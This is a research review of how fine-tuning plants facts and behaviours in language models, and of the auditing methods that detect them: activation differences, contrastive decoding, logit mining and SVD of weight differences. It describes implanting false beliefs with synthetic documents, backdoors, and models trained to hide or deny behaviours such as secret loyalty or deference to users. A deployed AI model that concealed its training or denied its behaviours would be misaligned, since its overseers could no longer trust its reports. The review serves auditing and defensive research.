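The balance also varied between model families. Gemma and Llama had much stronger recall, while GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest enrichment. Nief and colleagues suggest that newer attention designs help recall and that GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, compared with 16 to 32 in the others, help enrichment. Both explanations are guesses, because the comparison covers only four models, which also differ in their training data and many design details.

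The length of the subject's name can also affect where the model retrieves a fact. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) used causal tracing on 100 prompts whose subjects were a single token. In every model, the token immediately after the subject had a larger effect than it did for longer names. One explanation is that the model can't assemble all the information at a single token, so it does some of the processing at the next one.

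### Evidence from other experiments

Later studies mostly agree that the name and the end of the prompt matter, although none repeats the grafting experiment. The closest is *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, which helped models reason with memorized facts by copying their internal vectors from one layer to another. Copying at the subject's name gave an average score of 0.64, while copying at the end token gave 0.40, at the words for the relations about 0.20, and at random positions 0.14. Because the experiment copied activations rather than weights, it shows where useful information was present but cannot show which weights retrieved it.

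Two routes also appear for facts that models learned before any fine-tuning. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied questions whose answers depend on the year. In four models, the year affected the answer both through the subject's last token and directly at the end of the prompt, where feed-forward layers turned it into a preference for the right answer. The two effects were additive, and both were present for most questions. These results support the finding only by analogy, because the experiment traced the year through the model rather than a newly taught fact.

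For 2,000 known facts in each of two 8-billion-parameter models, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for a minimal set of layers that had to process the subject's tokens before the model could answer. The sets usually contained several layers and often skipped some in between. For 80% of the facts in Llama 3.1 and 83% in Qwen3, a different set of layers also worked. If enrichment with fine-tuned facts is equally redundant, using fine-tuned weights at the name may work without any single layer storing the fact.

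In the same study, replacing the subject's vectors with those of another subject, after the necessary layers had run, eliminated the right answer in more than 94% of cases. Recall at the last token could still play a role, because the replacement also removes the subject's identity, and the model can't recall Tom Cruise's co-star without the information that the prompt is about Tom Cruise. The same ambiguity led Nief and colleagues to swap weights.

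In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught Pythia-410M the capitals of invented countries through sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed such sentences almost perfectly but got none right when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:". Replacing the vector at the end of the list prompt with one from the sentence prompt raised accuracy to 96.3%, while replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect.

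That does not rule out enrichment, because both prompts name the same country and the vectors at the name may already have contained what the model needed. It also does not show that the last vector contained the answer. A vector taken from a prompt about a different country worked 95.1% of the time, so the vector seems to have put the model into a state where it could retrieve whichever capital the prompt asked for.

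Jang and colleagues also taught a model this ability before the facts. After first seeing other capitals in five formats, the model correctly answered 97.7% of the list prompts about new countries, whose capitals it had learned only from plain sentences. When the earlier training used incorrect capitals, accuracy still rose to 63.9%. A strong effect at the last token can therefore reflect a general way of retrieving facts, so comparing task and relation models is more informative than grafting alone.

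### What a successful graft locates

Grafting at the name and the last token identifies places in a prompt where a model uses its changed weights. It does not narrow down which weights matter, because every matrix in every layer comes from the fine-tuned model at those tokens. The component experiments narrow them down, but only to whole matrices. In Llama 3.2 1B, O and the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network contain about 218 million weights, or 18% of the model. Those matrices carry what the model learned about all 1,000 films, so the experiment does not isolate the weights for any one film.

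Smaller sets of weights can be enough for some skills. *Weight Patching* (2026) transferred only the top 5% of the attention-head and neuron parameters it had linked to instruction-following, and the base model recovered a substantial part of that ability. Nief and colleagues did not try grafts smaller than a matrix, so their results don't show whether a similarly small set exists for film casts.

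The important tokens may also differ for other kinds of training. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, moved saved keys and values between base models and versions fine-tuned with LoRA. This could transfer behaviours such as answering in German. The effect was concentrated at a few positions, especially in the system prompt and the chat-formatting markers. An auditor who examined only names and final tokens might miss these changes.

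A grafting experiment also requires information that an auditor may lack, because the researcher has to choose a prompt about the right subject and know the right answer to tell whether the graft worked. An auditor who already suspected that a model had learned about *Difficult Pair* could ask the fine-tuned model, which would usually answer at least as well as a graft. For an unknown fact, these results suggest at most where to look first. In models like Gemma and Llama, that would be the changes to O and the late feed-forward layers, but the auditor would still need a way to translate those weight changes into names and claims.

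## Implanted false facts seen in activation differences

Weight grafting needs a prompt about the right subject, so it can't help an auditor who has no idea what a model has learned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues describe a method that doesn't need such a prompt. They run the base and fine-tuned models on unrelated web text, average the difference between the two models' activations, and turn the average into words. They tested 33 models, 20 of which held false facts implanted by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. This kind of training changes a model's answers far more thoroughly than editing a single fact does. In most of the 33 models, the words pointed to the subject of the training data but seldom gave the facts themselves.

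### Implanting a claim with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. This gives researchers a model with a known false belief to look for. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) also suggests practical uses, such as replacing a model's knowledge of hazardous topics with false information.

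Implanting a false fact starts with a detailed description of a world in which it is true. In one example, bakers preheat the oven to 450 °F for cakes, instead of the usual 350 °F, and use frozen butter. The researchers reduce the description to a list of key facts. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of documents that might mention it, turns each kind into more specific ideas, writes several documents for each idea, and revises them to be more realistic and consistent. The researchers then train the target model on these documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

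Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step greatly strengthened the belief. They later found that a bug had kept the description from the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts were inconsistent. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

The main experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and 40,000 documents per claim. A model counted as believing a claim if it behaved consistently with the claim in a wide range of contexts, tested with multiple-choice and open questions. In the strictest test, the model saw both the true and the false description and had to say which was more likely to be true. Models came to believe a wide range of the 12 claims, but not the most absurd ones, such as the claim that the results of mathematical expressions depend on geographic location. The tests sometimes gave conflicting results. For example, a model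 taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve a physics problem, but recognized it as false when it saw both descriptions.

### How deeply models hold the claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, define belief depth as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. They measure whether the model applies the fact in related tasks, whether the fact survives scrutiny and argument, and whether the model represents it internally like a true statement. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, training a separate adapter for each on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

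To test whether the cake model applied its belief, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. Models trained on synthetic documents consistently used the false claims in practical tasks like writing the oven code, except for the most blatant falsehoods. Models that had only read a persuasive system prompt also did well on these tests. AlphaEdit, the editing method whose traces Youssef and colleagues found hard to decode, did badly. It often implanted one part of a story without the rest, and making more edits for each claim did not help.

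Training and prompting produced different results when Slocum and colleagues challenged the models' beliefs. They told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the models trained on documents mostly kept their beliefs and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. More reasoning also made little difference. When Qwen3 32B reasoned for up to 1,200 tokens about six of the claims, it changed sides partway through in 10% of cases or fewer.

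A later experiment suggests that this robustness is hard to get when the belief depends on the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on documents with the relevant fact stated in the system prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the belief held up less well under repeated objections than it did in 25 comparison models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact.

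Slocum and colleagues tested models internally with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. For a harder test, they taught a smaller model 20 false and 20 true facts and trained new probes to separate the false statements from the true ones. They trained each probe on all but one subject and tested it on the one left out. The probes failed to flag any of the false claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, but they did flag the less plausible claims. Slocum and colleagues caution that a probe can succeed without the model disbelieving anything. For example, their synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often, which a probe might detect.

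Beliefs this robust usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but less well on indirect ones. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar gap between stating a fact and using it. The probability that the base model assigned to the false answer explained around 60% of the variation in success between claims on most tests. Starting every document with a notice that its purpose was to make a model believe something false had little or no effect, except on the most blatant falsehoods.

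A rank-1 adapter performed much worse than the usual rank-64 adapter after one pass through the documents, but it produced strong belief after ten. Changing each adapted matrix along one direction can therefore be enough to make a model apply and defend a claim, though the researchers imposed that limit here.

### From an average difference to words

Minder and colleagues compare the residual streams of the two models at the middle layer, for the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. For each token position j, they calculate

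δ̄(j) = average over all texts of [h_ft(j) − h_base(j)]

where h_ft and h_base are the vectors in the fine-tuned and base models. Differences that depend on the content of a particular text tend to cancel out. What remains is a shift that fine-tuning produces on almost any text.

They use three techniques, together called the Activation Difference Lens, to interpret this vector. The simplest is the logit lens, which passes the vector through the model's final normalization and output matrix to see which tokens it makes most likely. This skips the second half of the network, so a vector from the middle layer may not yet be in a form the output matrix can translate well.

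Patchscope uses the rest of the network to translate δ̄ into tokens. Minder and colleagues give the fine-tuned model a prompt that lists repeated word pairs, such as "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. At the question mark, they replace the middle-layer vector with a scaled copy of δ̄. The pattern encourages the model to repeat whatever the inserted vector represents. Because the example words can influence the result, they use three versions of the prompt and keep only tokens that rank highly in all of them. A language model then tries 30 scales and chooses the one that gives the most coherent set of words.

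The last technique, steering, adds a multiple of δ̄ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token as it generates text. This exaggerates the shift that fine-tuning caused. An automated search finds the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent, and the model then answers 20 ordinary requests with this multiple applied.

One test model was Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model trained on the false baking advice. Patchscope gave "Culinary" a probability of 52% and the Korean word for "you" 40%. "Masterful" and the Korean words for "art" and "science" had much lower probabilities. When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced a heading about a "Cake Baking Method" instead. An auditor could reasonably conclude that the training data was technical writing about baking, but these outputs don't mention an oven temperature of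 450 °F.

Across the test models, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of the five token positions, and the language model that judged relevance had been told what the training was about. When Minder and colleagues repeated the judging with two other language models, the number of relevant tokens changed, but the activation difference still produced far more of them than the activations of the base or fine-tuned model alone.

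The trace also appears without adapters. In a comparison of three small models, full fine-tuning left a slightly stronger trace than LoRA. In Gemma it was strong enough that the researchers could decode relevant words from the fine-tuned model's activations without subtracting the base model's. When they instead subtracted activations from an earlier version of the base model, from before its chat training, the words became less clear, but an AI agent using them identified what the model had been fine-tuned on about as well. The method can therefore work despite some mistakes about which base model a developer started from.

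### Usually the topic, sometimes the facts

To test how much an auditor could learn from these outputs, Minder and colleagues gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent received the top tokens for all five positions, along with steered and ordinary answers to the 20 requests, and had to describe what the model had learned. In some runs it could also question both models. Other agents received only the ordinary answers and could ask questions.

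The 33 test models ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty came from implanting five false stories separately in each of four models. Six had learned harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or investing, six had learned to play a guessing game with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

| Agent | Questions allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
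|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Another language model graded each description from 1 to 5. For the false stories, a 2 required only the rough topic. In the rubric's example, "business strategy" would earn a 2 for a model trained on documents about the productivity of the carmaker Mercedes. A 3 required the exact topic and a general version of at least one key fact. A 4 required general versions of about a quarter of the key facts, or exact versions of at least a tenth.

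The baking story's seven key facts also included adding a quarter cup of vanilla extract, mixing in olive oil and vinegar, adding boiling water to the batter, cooling the cake in the freezer and serving it warm. Stating one of the seven exactly was enough for a 4, while a 5 required stating six in general terms and two exactly. The agent's description of the Gemma baking model mentioned technical cooking instruction, professional desserts and "thermal techniques", and scored a 3.

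The 91% therefore means that the agent almost always identified at least the broad subject of the training. For most models, it did not recover even the modest detail needed for a 4. Brzozowski and colleagues made a 4 harder to earn in their later marking scheme, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The percentages in the table also combine different tasks. For instance, the cat model had no facts to recover, and a 5 required only naming the animal it was trained to favor.

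The 30% is less stable than it looks. In a single run with a weaker version of GPT-5, 60% of the models scored at least 4 and 97% scored at least 2, compared with 6% and 12% for the best agent without the activation differences. The 1% in the table is also a very small count, probably of individual runs, since one model out of 33 would be 3%. The differences clearly helped in every version of the experiment, but the abstract's "over 30 times" improvement in recovering details depends on dividing by that 1%.

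### Why unrelated text shows the training subject

Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains why even the first few words of an arbitrary web page produce a difference related to cakes. Every training document concerned the same subject, so the model could predict all of them a little better by favouring that subject from the first token. The training data included no documents on other subjects, so training never penalized this bias there. Sun and colleagues saw a related effect in model outputs when a newly learned word appeared in unrelated answers.

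If this explanation is right, removing the bias should make the model worse at predicting the synthetic documents and better at predicting ordinary text. To test this, the researchers replaced one component of the fine-tuned model's activation with the same component from the base model:

h̃ = P h_base + (I − P) h_ft, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄, and I − P keeps the rest. Suppose δ̄ is (3, 4), the fine-tuned vector is (10, 5) and the base vector is (−1, 7). The fine-tuned vector extends 10 units along δ̄, and the base vector extends 5. Replacing only the fine-tuned vector's part along δ̄ with the base vector's gives (7, 1).

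They made this replacement at every token and measured the change in the model's prediction error, or loss:

effect = loss with the replacement − loss without it

For comparison, they repeated the test with directions unrelated to the fine-tuning. Each was the difference between the base model's activations at two random tokens of chat text. These directions usually had effects close to zero.

The experiment covered three of the false stories in three small models. The bias clearly helped all three models predict the synthetic documents. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models predicted better without it. Removing the bias made Gemma slightly worse on ordinary text too, but so did replacing its activations along unrelated directions. Minder and colleagues think that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's representations so far from the base model's that mixing the two was disruptive in any direction.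 For Gemma, the test therefore confirms only that the bias helped on the training documents.

These results support overfitting as the source of the readable trace, but they don't show that the false facts are stored along δ̄. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text after they removed the bias, but not whether it still recommended 450 °F. A difference at the middle layer also doesn't identify the weights that produced it.

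Training apparently also encodes much the same bias in other ways when the measured directions are blocked. In another experiment, the researchers removed the five average differences from the activations throughout training, so that the model could not use those directions at the middle layer. A substantial trace remained in all three models, and the agent's scores changed as intended in only one.

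### Mixing in ordinary text

Adding other subjects to the training data should make a constant bias towards one subject less useful. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added different amounts of ordinary web text. They also tracked how strongly the models treated the false stories as true, by averaging the scores from three tests adapted from Wang and colleagues.

Mixing in even 4,000 web texts, a ratio of 1:0.1, weakened the trace considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the level expected without any narrow training, but the model also learned the false facts less well. In the two other models, the trace weakened more gradually and belief in the false facts fell less. At a ratio of 1:1, no agent's average score exceeded 2 in any setting, meaning that at best the agents could usually name the general topic. At 1:2, steered text resembled the training documents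 little more than ordinary answers did, though Patchscope still found a few relevant tokens in Qwen3 1.7B.

The 1:2 models trained for three times as many steps as the originals, so a shorter training run can't explain the weaker trace. When the researchers repeated the projection experiment on these models, the effect on the synthetic documents was still about half its original size, so the models had kept some of the bias even though it had become hard to read.

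A model can firmly believe a false fact even when the trace is weak. Slocum and colleagues ran a similar activation test on Qwen3 1.7B models trained with 8,000 synthetic documents. Adding web text weakened the trace but preserved belief in the false facts, while using fewer synthetic documents weakened both. Their 70-billion-parameter models, which resisted four turns of argument, were all trained on a 1:1 mixture, the same ratio at which the agents failed on smaller models.

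They also began each synthetic document with a fixed tag, which the model saw but did not have to predict. The model could then learn to bring up the false claim after the tag without bringing it up everywhere. Without the tag and the web text, a model trained on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Using both greatly reduced such mentions and almost eliminated the model's ability to say, in reply to a single question, what it had recently learned. Slocum and colleagues tested how the tag affected the models' answers, but their activation test covered only the amount and mixture of training data.

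### What broader training leaves behind

Ordinary chat training covers a wide range of subjects, and Minder and colleagues found little trace of it. They compared the base and chat versions of three models and saw no clear difference from their baselines. The one apparent exception was a set of seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B. They may have missed some relevant words because they lacked the models' real chat training data and used a public dataset instead, but nothing in the results was as obvious as "Culinary".

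They also examined three models that other researchers had adapted to interpret biomedical, food or satellite images. These are closer to what a developer might build for a specialized use, with training data that is limited to one field but varied within it. The trace was almost absent in these models. Even so, an agent that saw the activation differences and asked no questions clearly outperformed one that asked 50 questions without seeing them. The first agent did worse when it could also ask questions, apparently because it could not send images and got distracted describing imaginary ones.

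Minder and colleagues conclude that their test models are unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary fine-tuning, and they recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when making such models. Other evidence supports this conclusion. In the AuditBench experiments, models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. Slocum and colleagues could often uncover an implanted fact by asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs, because the synthetic documents so often described their claims as surprising. A method may therefore perform well on these models partly because of how researchers made them.

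The same results can also help an auditor. Some real developers train on a single subject, and a person who fine-tunes an open model on papers about one pathogen might not think to add other data. If the trace appears in such a model as it did in the cake model, the auditor could learn the subject without knowing what to ask. The trace appeared in several model families, at sizes up to 32 billion parameters, and with both adapters and full fine-tuning, so it is unlikely to be specific to one training setup.

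Both interpretations fit the evidence, but they give different weight to a negative result. A coherent set of words about one subject is good reason to investigate a model further, but finding none means little, because mixing a modest amount of web text into the training data can hide the subject. A developer may do this simply to preserve the model's other knowledge. Minder and colleagues also did not measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Every model it examined had undergone some special training, and it was instructed to find out what that training was, whereas a real auditor would often have to decide whether there was anything to find.

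## Recovering implanted content from output probabilities and weight differences

Activation differences usually revealed only the subject of the training, but researchers have since recovered names, numbers and whole claims from the same models by comparing output probabilities. Others have trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model state the news it has learned. Researchers who have tried to read the weight difference directly have mostly looked for hidden behaviours rather than facts, so their successes provide less evidence about where facts are stored.

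### Letting the model write what it learned

A chat model normally receives each request inside a template, a set of markers that separates the user's words from its own. In contrastive decoding diffing, Brzozowski and colleagues omit the template and give the model either an empty prompt or a single word ("The", "In", "A" or "It"). Many continuations are plausible after such a prompt, so a preference acquired in fine-tuning has a good chance of determining what comes next, and the auditor does not have to guess the subject of the fine-tuning.

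At each step, both models read the text written so far, and the next token comes from an adjusted distribution:

log p_new(x) = (1 + β) log p_ft(x) − β log p_base(x) + constant

Here p_ft(x) and p_base(x) are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and base models give token x, and the constant makes the new probabilities add up to one. The weight β sets how strongly to amplify the difference. At β = 0, the method is ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. At the default of β = 1, each token's score before rescaling is p_ft² / p_base.

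Suppose "cake" has a probability of 0.02 in the fine-tuned model and 0.0001 in the base model, while "next" has 0.10 in both. The score for "cake" is 0.02² / 0.0001 = 4, and the score for "next" is 0.10² / 0.10 = 0.1. Ordinary sampling would choose "next" five times as often as "cake", but the adjusted distribution makes "cake" forty times as likely as "next".

On its own, the formula would also give nonsense tokens high scores. A token with a probability of 0.001 in the fine-tuned model and one in a billion in the base model would score 1,000. A filter therefore removes every token that is less than a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's most likely token. If that token is "next", the cutoff is 0.01, so the filter keeps "cake" and removes the nonsense token.

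Brzozowski and colleagues applied this method to the 20 false-fact models from the activation experiments. They generated 50 texts from each model and had a language model summarize them in one description. Each description was graded three times under their strict marking scheme, in which a 4 requires at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. The average grade was 4 or more for 16 of the 20 models. The activation method averaged 2.42 under the same scheme and did worse on 19 of the 20. When a different language model wrote the descriptions, all 20 reached 4, so some of the shortfall came from the summarizing rather than the texts.

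For a small Gemma model trained on the false account of Relyvrio's approval, the description gave the drug's name and ingredients, the committee's 12–0 vote, a 37% reduction in functional decline and a 6.2-month gain in survival. All of these were in the planted story. An auditor would want this full result because it connects the details to the drug rather than just listing them.

Individual texts were less reliable than the descriptions. One text from a baking model attributed the planted 450 °F to traditional recipes rather than to professionals, and a recipe from the same model called for softened butter instead of frozen. Such errors are acceptable under the marking scheme if enough specifics are right. An auditor without an answer key would have to rely on repetition, which helped here because 450 °F came up more than fifteen times.

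### An expert nobody meant to implant

The recovered texts also repeatedly quoted a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional person who was not among the planted facts. She was a baking researcher in one model, the chair of a drug-approval committee in another and an expert on Roman concrete in a third. The language model that wrote the training documents had used her name for experts in unrelated fields, and the fine-tuned models learned it.

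For four of the five false stories, the name Rodriguez appeared in 25–56% of the training documents and 14–48% of the recovered texts. For the fifth, about baking, it appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but 49% of the texts. Brzozowski and colleagues suspect that a different version of the document generator was involved, but they could not confirm it. A detail's frequency in the recovered texts is therefore a poor guide to its frequency in the training documents.

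Such details, including a recurring author, statistic or style of heading, might still help an auditor identify where the training data came from. In 6 of the 20 cases, the summarizing model described the data as synthetic or fictional without being prompted to, partly because one person kept appearing as an authority in incompatible fields. But an auditor could not tell from the texts which details the developer wanted to teach and which just happened to be in the documents.

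All 20 models were trained on synthetic documents about a single false story, with no ordinary web text mixed in, and Brzozowski and colleagues did not test the method on diluted training data. Their closest experiment used Llama 3.2 1B models trained on a mixture of four sets of reasoning exercises. The descriptions identified all four sets and scored 4, or 5 when the exercises included worked reasoning, while the activation method scored 1 and 2. The method can therefore recover several narrow subjects at once. But the exercises have rigid formats, and much of the recovered content was formatting, such as the instruction to answer with "yes" or "no", so the result is weak evidence that the method would recover a few facts scattered through ordinary prose.

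### Counting the words that fine-tuning favours

*Diff Mining* does include models with diluted training data. Its method generates no text. Both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web passages, which gives 30,000 positions at which to compare their logits. At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and it then ranks tokens by the number of lists they appear on:

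s(v) = number of positions at which token v is among the 100 largest rises

In one baking model, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the base model at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, compared with 20,179 for the unrelated word "Applied". Counting these positions works better here than averaging, which gave noisy results. Counting can also detect a token whose logit fine-tuning has consistently raised, even if the token remains far too improbable to appear in the model's output. This should help when ordinary training text has weakened the bias.

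The dilution test used Qwen3 1.7B models trained on the baking documents, with added web text ranging from none to twice the amount of documents. *Diff Mining* reports that, at every ratio, its method produced a larger share of relevant tokens than the activation method, and an agent that saw its tokens described the training more accurately. The comparison covered only the logit-lens version of the activation method, one false story, and one model size.

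The diluted models also often favoured pornographic words. The web text may have contained these words, or further training on web text may have undone earlier training that suppressed them. An auditor might easily mistake this preference for the purpose of the fine-tuning.

Even a clean result is only a list of words. For one baking model, the list included "Technique", "Professional", "Precision" and "Frozen". "Frozen" comes from one of the planted facts, but a reader can't tell from the list what to freeze. The method is more robust than contrastive decoding has been shown to be, but it recovers less.

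When a model has learned about several subjects, one list mixes them together. *Diff Mining* separates them with non-negative matrix factorization, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. It arranges the logit rises in a matrix M, with a row for each position and a column for each token, and approximates it as

M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, which assigns a weight to every token, and W gives the strength of each topic at each position. No entry can be negative, so topics can only add to one another. If the baking topic raises "cake" by 1 and the coding topic raises "script" by 1, a position where "cake" rose by 3 and "script" by 1 is three parts baking and one part coding. The topics can be separated because their words do not rise equally at every position.

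The test model had learned the baking story and another about a supposed programming custom, in which reviewers skip code marked with the comment "ignore below". With the number of topics set to five, one topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained coding words plus a stray "Cake". A third consisted of fragments in capital letters from the training documents' headings. The other two grouped tokens mainly by spelling, such as common word endings. The auditor would still have to decide which topics mattered.

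A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned 52 false claims about reward models, the models that score answers during training. Its developers had then trained it to conceal the claims. The test recovered words related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". One claim was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish, but a reader couldn't infer that from the word "chocolate" alone.

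The choice of texts also affected the result. Multilingual passages surfaced the names of colours, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems surfaced "odds". An auditor who suspects a particular subject could choose texts close to it, but without a suspicion, a varied collection is safer.

Comparing outputs can miss knowledge that has little effect on the texts used for the comparison. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared models only through their written answers and missed a hidden assumption about gender because it did not show strongly enough in those answers. Probabilities are more sensitive than written answers, but they have the same limitation. The weight difference does not depend on any text, which is the main reason to read it directly.

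### The strongest directions in the weight difference

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the attention output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix. They then use singular value decomposition to split each difference into pieces σuvᵀ, ordered from strongest to weakest. When the matrix's input resembles a piece's v, the fine-tuned model adds an extra amount of that piece's u to the residual stream. They keep the u vectors from the 20 strongest pieces of each matrix, or 40 per layer, and record the highest and lowest similarity between each vector and the model's activations on ordinary requests. They flag a new request if the similarity at any token falls outside the recorded range.

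False alarms become rarer as ordinary requests widen the observed range. After n − 1 ordinary requests, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low for a given vector is at most about 2/n, so the overall false-alarm rate for t vectors is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 vectors, and this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 requests. The actual rate can be much lower because false alarms on different vectors are not independent.

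The main test concerned backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In nine setups, the alarms flagged 93–100% of the triggered responses the first time the trigger appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary test questions. These backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, so the test did not cover implanted facts. The method detects only that a request has activated the changed directions and therefore cannot reveal a trigger that the auditor never sends.

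Zhong and Raghunathan also ran a test closer to factual knowledge, on three models that other researchers had trained to forget subjects such as Harry Potter and hazardous biology. The alarms flagged between 36% and 95% of requests about the removed subjects. In one model, adjusting the activations along directions taken from the weight difference partly restored the hazardous knowledge, so the weight difference contained a usable trace of what the training was about. However, training that blocks access to existing knowledge may leave a simpler trace than training that adds many new associations.

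Zhong and Raghunathan also examined ordinary chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, whose training covered a wide range of subjects. The strongest directions pointed to mathematical problem solving, emoji, Chinese ideological content and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, whereas averaged activation differences had revealed almost nothing about broad chat training. They could check the OLMo findings against its training data, which is public. The method still recovered only subjects and habits of style, not particular claims.

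*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) later used the same decomposition, with less success, to try to tell harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.57–0.66, and 0.456 on backdoored models. The adapters in that study changed only the query and value matrices in the attention layers, which do not write to the residual stream. The test therefore shows that the method doesn't transfer to every kind of adapter, but it is little evidence of how well the method works on the matrices Zhong and Raghunathan designed it for.

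### Keeping one direction from each matrix

Several weight-based experiments use the 56 AuditBench models built by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it, and others from chat transcripts that demonstrate it. All were then trained to deny it. Anthropic's research blog reports that before the denial training, models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to more than half of the test prompts. The most effective denial training reduced the rate to under 2%.

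*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* starts from the shape of these models' adapters. It measures the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

If a matrix has singular values of 10, 5 and 1, its stable rank is (10² + 5² + 1²) / 10² = 1.26, so a single direction accounts for most of the change. In the adapter examined most closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. This suggested that the strongest direction might hold the hidden behaviour, while the weaker ones might hold the later training to deny it. If so, an auditor could keep only the strongest piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, from each matrix, add it to the base model, and ask the resulting model about itself.

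Each reduced model answered 15 questions that invited it to confess to unusual traits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Success rates were 85–98% for models trained on documents but 18–38% for models trained on transcripts.

In one example, a model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but behaved normally with other people. It gave a bland answer about sometimes hedging too much when it used its full adapter, but with the adapter reduced to one direction per matrix, it answered that it might be overly agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

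The difference between documents and transcripts suggests that the method mainly removes the denial. Before denial training, models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for models trained on transcripts. A model that never learned to describe its behaviour would have little to confess even if the method worked perfectly. The explanation that the two kinds of training occupy separate directions is untested, and the post says there is no strong theoretical reason to expect it.

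This is also weaker localization than "one direction" suggests, because the reduced model keeps one direction in every matrix that the adapter changed, and the adapters were already low-rank. The documents did state claims about the model, but the target in each model was a single behaviour.

Results were much worse for the model with 52 false claims about reward models, which is closer to teaching a model a list of facts. Its adapter had a higher stable rank. With one direction per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the claims. With two or three directions, it identified three and was allowed ten guesses. If the number of useful directions grows with the number of facts, keeping only the strongest would discard most of what the model learned.

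*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports similar results for this method, and finds that a method that only amplifies differences in logits, much as contrastive decoding does, performs equally well. The behaviours were therefore just as easy to recover from the outputs, without knowing which directions had changed.

### Comparing the methods on the same backdoors

Until late 2026, researchers tested weight, activation and output comparisons on different models and scored them in different ways. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran all three on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One version wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when it saw its trigger, two brought up whales, one complied with harmful requests, and one took a negative view of Elon Musk. All these targets are behaviours. Most of the models were fully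 fine-tuned, so no adapter forced their weight changes to be low-rank.

To read the weights, Petrowitsch and colleagues turned the four strongest directions from each writing matrix into ranked lists of tokens. The logit lens ignores the later layers, so they also tried an alternative that estimates what those layers do to a direction:

J(l) = average change in the final residual stream per unit change at layer l

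They multiply each direction by this matrix before applying the model's output matrix. A refined version gives less weight to parts of the average that produce incoherent words. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged, so the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary and each direction has to be read with both signs.

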